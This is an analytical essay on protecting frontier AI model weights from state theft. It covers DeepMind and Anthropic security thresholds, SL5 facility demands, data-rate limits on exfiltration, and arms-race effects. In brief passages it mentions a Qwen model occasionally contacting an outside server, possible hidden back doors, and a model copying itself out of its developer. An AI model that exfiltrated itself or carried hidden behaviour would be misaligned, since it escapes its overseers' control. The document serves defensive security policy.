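That dependence could become a problem. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that look for software flaws, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a general model that is good at both. At a conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was considering limiting some of its models' abilities. Yet China doesn't seem about to stop publishing models. At the same conference, Colville reports, ministers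 from 20 countries, including Iran, agreed to work together more closely on open-source technology.

If it did, copies already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind. The gap in the example might then take twelve months to close instead of six, doubling the value of a theft to Russia. China would be unaffected, because its own agencies could still use the unpublished models.

A foreign intelligence service might also distrust a Chinese model. Researchers at Cohere Labs found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on their own computers, very occasionally tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server. Security companies reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident than a deliberate back door. An agency can block such connections or keep the model off the internet, but the model needs some connection to a foreign network to attack it. A stolen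 American model could raise similar doubts, since its developer might have hidden something in it.

### Who could run a model this large?

K3.1 Pro is far too big for an ordinary computer. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. An Nvidia H100, a powerful older AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them to hold the compressed weights and 70 to hold the full version. Three servers with eight chips each would hold the compressed model with some memory left over.

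The model also has to run fast enough. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 100 attempts a month come to 10 billion tokens, or about 3,900 a second. Much of that is text the model reads, which it processes faster than text it writes, and K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token. So a few dozen chips might be enough, and a few hundred almost certainly would be.

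OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, so a stolen one might need more chips. Still, these are small numbers for a government. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Russia's share of the remainder should be ample for 100 attempts a month. Even Iran and North Korea could probably acquire a few dozen chips despite sanctions, although there is little public evidence of what they have.

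A chip shortage matters much more for attacks on a huge scale. To run one, even China would have to take chips from its AI companies for a few days, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that American export controls already limit the chips those companies have.

A state without enough chips has another reason to prefer a free model. It can rent hardware from a cloud company under a false name and run K3.1 Pro there, as thousands of legitimate customers might. Running stolen weights on the same hardware would risk exposure. A stolen model is therefore less useful to Iran and North Korea than expected from its test scores.

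A theft would probably give China the most additional successful attacks, because it has the most hardware and hackers. Russia would probably gain more relative to its current abilities. It has skilled hackers, a war in which to use them and enough computing power for a serious campaign, but no frontier model of its own. North Korea and Iran would gain less in total, though a few well-chosen break-ins could still make a theft worthwhile for them.

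## Google DeepMind's security levels and automated AI research

Google DeepMind recommends its strongest security for models that can do AI research, and a much lower level for models that can hack. But a country with few chips and no AI industry can still use a stolen model to attack networks, though it would need many chips and an AI industry to build a better model with it.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, sets a threshold for each dangerous ability and recommends a matching security level. The levels come from RAND's scale, except 2+, which the company added.

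| Ability | What a model has to do to reach the threshold | Level | Google DeepMind's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources do severe extra harm | 2+ | Defences are hard to build, but these attackers are probably not good at stealing weights |
| Cyberattack | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe extra harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make higher security not worth its cost |
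| Manipulation | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | 2+ | The harm comes slowly and society can defend itself |
| Speeding up AI research | Have already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the speed comes partly from the systems around the model |
| Automating AI research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models |

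Level 2+ is new in this version. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo criticized an earlier version for recommending only SL2 for a model that substantially helped people cause mass casualties.

Google DeepMind's framework already gave AI research its highest security recommendation in 2025. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety policies, described that year's version as recommending about SL4 once humans are "basically out of the AI R&D loop" and about SL3 slightly before that. When it introduced the levels in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said they helped it identify where the greatest risk called for the strongest protection. According to the current version, AI research ranks so high because the theft of a model that speeds it up could have lasting effects on how well society adapts to powerful AI and governs it.

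The thresholds may already matter in practice. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about its newest frontier model. According to Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company's assessment could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

### A ranking about the thief's next model

Google DeepMind's reasons for SL3 and SL4 are mostly about what a thief could build after the theft. That fits the goal of denying rival states a lead, though the company doesn't mention any country's lead. A stolen research model is most useful to a state with its own AI programme and many chips. AI Lab Watch guesses that a model that helped a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would only about triple its rate of progress, because computing power matters more than labour. A thief with fewer chips would presumably gain less.

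The ranking also suits the goal of preventing loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they have built. Google DeepMind worries that a thief would run a stolen model without adequate oversight. It also wants its security to stop a model from copying itself out of the company.

Google DeepMind's ranking does much less to prevent state weaponization. It assigns SL4 to automated AI research, an ability that few states have the chips to use, and SL4 might not even stop China, the most likely thief. Hacking ability, which any state with hackers can use, gets only SL2+, which isn't designed to stop states. Raising hacking to SL4 would keep out many states that SL2+ might not.

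If Google DeepMind considered weaponization separately, hacking would probably be the first capability to move to a higher security level. The company already concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at hacking, but it relies on defenders to adapt. Defenders can't easily adapt power station controllers, which a state preparing for war would want to attack.

The extra protection could be temporary. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its recommendations when other public models have similar abilities and weaker security. If downloadable models take six months to match a new model at hacking, SL4 would provide most of its benefit before the new model's release and during those six months.

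The security level for weapons might rise too. Google DeepMind set it by considering the people who would gain most from a model, and judged that they would be bad at stealing one. North Korea doesn't fit this reasoning, because it has skilled hackers but could still be short of weapons specialists. The framework has no threshold for helping a state's weapons programme, although Anthropic's policy once had one. Such a threshold would justify SL4 if a model could replace those specialists. The level for persuasion could stay the same, since a state can already run a similar campaign with a model it downloads.

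Google's actual security may be better than these recommendations, which the company describes as minimums that it may commonly exceed. Even level 2+ can include exercises that simulate advanced persistent threats, a term that usually refers to state hackers.

### Anthropic's wider definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also calls for its strongest safeguards when models automate research, but it covers more kinds of research. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly change the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

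This definition combines the two reasons for keeping a model from a rival state. A state can threaten international security by using a stolen model to design a weapon, even if it never catches up in AI. A change in the balance of power is closer to losing a lead in AI, although a new weapon could also change the balance.

Anthropic is also more explicit than Google DeepMind about who might steal a model. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through ordinary use or stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require about SL4, which seems too low if the attacker is a top-tier state. Its own plan includes exploratory projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but no date for achieving that security.

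As in the case of biological weapons, developers could disregard attackers bound by a credible safety regime. Anthropic adds here that members of such a regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. This makes sense if the worry is that a careless thief will lose control of a model, since the regime would require the thief to be careful.

The exemption makes less sense for weaponization. Countries that sign arms-control treaties still spy on one another. A state could follow every rule about safe AI research and still use a stolen model to hack into a rival's ministries, because Anthropic's rules cover only catastrophic harm. To justify the exemption, a regime would also have to restrict what its members do with each other's models, and inspectors would find it hard to check whether they complied.

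### Is one trigger enough?

Although the threshold mentions four fields, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to what current models do well. It also argues that automated AI research could speed up AI so much that all the other dangers in its policy would follow very quickly. On that view, a developer that monitors for automated AI research doesn't need to monitor for each of the other dangers separately.

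A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation and in a way that suggests further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. A year at double speed would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold improvement.

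Even if Anthropic is right about what follows automated research, dangerous abilities can also come before it, as hacking seems to have done. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking in September 2026 but doesn't expect to have automated researchers until 2028. A state that stole Astra in the meantime could use it without waiting for a breakthrough in AI research. Anthropic's table partly addresses this problem with a separate row for new biological weapons, but it has no row for hacking.

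The trigger may also come late. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress doesn't meet the speed test if it is no faster than before, even if it would have been much slower without AI. A model could therefore do much of the company's research and be an excellent hacker without reaching the threshold.

The same trigger might come early for nuclear weapons, because a state would still need years to build an enrichment plant even if automated AI research produced an AI model that is better at designing weapons, which could happen within months.

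The argument for a single trigger is strongest for dangers that nobody knows how to test for. Developers already test models for hacking ability, and they do it better than they test for almost any other danger on the list. Anthropic itself says that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. A hacking threshold that required SL4 would be a good candidate.

### What SL5 would take

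Google DeepMind and Anthropic both stop at about SL4, even for automated research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the next level would require. The March 2026 draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators. The task force plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard is mainly intended for companies close to fully automating AI research.

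The draft covers only the measures that companies have to start years in advance.

| Area | Main demands | What makes it slow or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights stay in isolated "enclaves", each in one building | Training one model across several sites may become impossible |
| Buildings | Shielded rooms based on the standards for American intelligence facilities, with no wireless devices | Companies have to build new facilities |
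| Chips | Memory that the rest of the computer can't read, encrypted links between chips, protection against tampering | Chipmakers have to design these features in, which takes years |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, close monitoring, two people to approve critical operations on the weights | Private vetting may not be good enough without help from the government |
| Incoming data | Isolation and screening of everything from outside | Nobody can reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has tampered with |

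Only tested and digitally signed code can run inside an enclave. Both human researchers and AI models that work as researchers therefore do their experiments elsewhere on the sealed network.

The last defence is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Suppose the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, like those of the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model has to send out 25,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that requires a bandwidth of 100 kilobytes a second. With the limit set there, a thief who took over all the bandwidth would need 162 days to copy the weights, which gives the company time to notice. Thiergart and colleagues suggest lowering the limit further by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

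The limit is much less effective for a popular commercial service. If customers need ten million tokens a second, the service needs 400 times the bandwidth, and the same theft takes less than ten hours. Dividing the service among 100 sites would raise that to about 40 days per site, but would also give the thief 100 places to try. The SL5 network has no outside connections, so a company couldn't sell access to a model there over the internet. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for users at SL5.

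### How long it would take

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Until then, a company could keep working at a lower security level, as long as the buildings, chips and vetting system were ready. AI Lab Watch thinks that preparing in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive.

If a company waits until research is moving at twice the normal speed before ordering the protection, it will make a year's worth of normal progress before the protection is in place, even if that takes only six months. It would do better to give the order while its models are still some way from the threshold.

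In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have started on parts of SL4 and some seemed to be at a much lower level. This was her personal impression and is now well over a year old, but no company has published enough about its security for outsiders to make a better estimate. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

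### Why developers have to choose

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommends that the American government build and own them, after testing smaller ones that run models but don't train them. SL5 would also slow research. AI Lab Watch expects it to hold back any company that adopts it alone, and says that strong security therefore requires coordination.

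Companies also have too little reason to spend money on security because, as Nevo points out, a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its model. If a state uses stolen weights to shut down a town's water supply, the town bears most of the damage. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* recommend public investment in measures that a single company can't justify commercially. The report discloses that some of its authors work for security companies that could profit from its advice.

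A developer with limited money and time has to choose which models get the strongest protection, SL5. An automated researcher is the natural choice because it can work inside a sealed network and the company gets much of its value from using it internally. Sealing off a hacking model would keep it from the defenders who need it to protect the public, so SL4 is a more practical goal, at least once the model is on sale. Before release, few people need the model, so the developer can restrict it much more tightly.

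Preventing weaponization is also easier than denying a lead because there is less to protect. Thiergart notes that an important research secret can be a couple of lines of code. An engineer could memorise those lines and leave with them despite shielded walls and data limits, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore base the building requirements on the threat. A company worried only about weights and their encryption keys needs different measures from one that also fears sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

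### Could better security make states race harder?

If a country expects its rival to steal any model it builds, it gains less from being first, because the lead won't last. Coming second is also less frightening when a country can steal the leader's model. Better security could therefore give both countries more reason to race.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect might be. Suppose a successful theft leaves the two countries equal. Then:

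advantage of winning = chance that the theft fails × (value of having the model alone − value of being the one without it)

In a hypothetical example, having the model alone is worth 100 and being without it is worth 0. Winning the race is then worth 20 more than losing it if a theft has an 80 percent chance of success, and 90 more if better security cuts that chance to 10 percent. Better security would also increase the advantage of winning with other numbers.

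The calculation doesn't account for how the winner uses its lead. AI Lab Watch argues that if a rival can immediately steal a developer's models, the developer can't put much effort into safety without falling behind. A company with a secure six-month lead could use some of that time for testing, or it might use it to go faster. Anthropic's promise to delay development applies when it is clearly ahead, but other companies may not delay.

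Countries also respond to what they believe about each other's security, and those beliefs may be far from the truth. AI Lab Watch points out that companies can't easily prove how secure they are. A rival that wrongly thinks it can still steal the winner's model has no new reason to race.

Sabotage may be a bigger problem. Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage a rival's models to rise steeply as research becomes automated, because a setback of a few weeks might then be impossible to make up. A country that can no longer steal its rival's model may decide to damage it instead, so companies should protect more than the secrecy of the weights. The SL5 draft also aims to keep models intact and available. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts rated a national strategy to deter both theft and sabotage as the most important item on their list.

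The racing objection is strongest against using SL5 for automated research, where a lead could grow quickly and a country might fear never catching up. It is much weaker against protecting a model for its hacking ability, since a rival can expect to download something similar within months. But one set of weights may contain both abilities, so a developer can't keep the hacking ability from Russia without also keeping the research ability from China. SL4 partly avoids this problem, because it could stop many weaker states while leaving China some chance of stealing the model if it tried hard enough.
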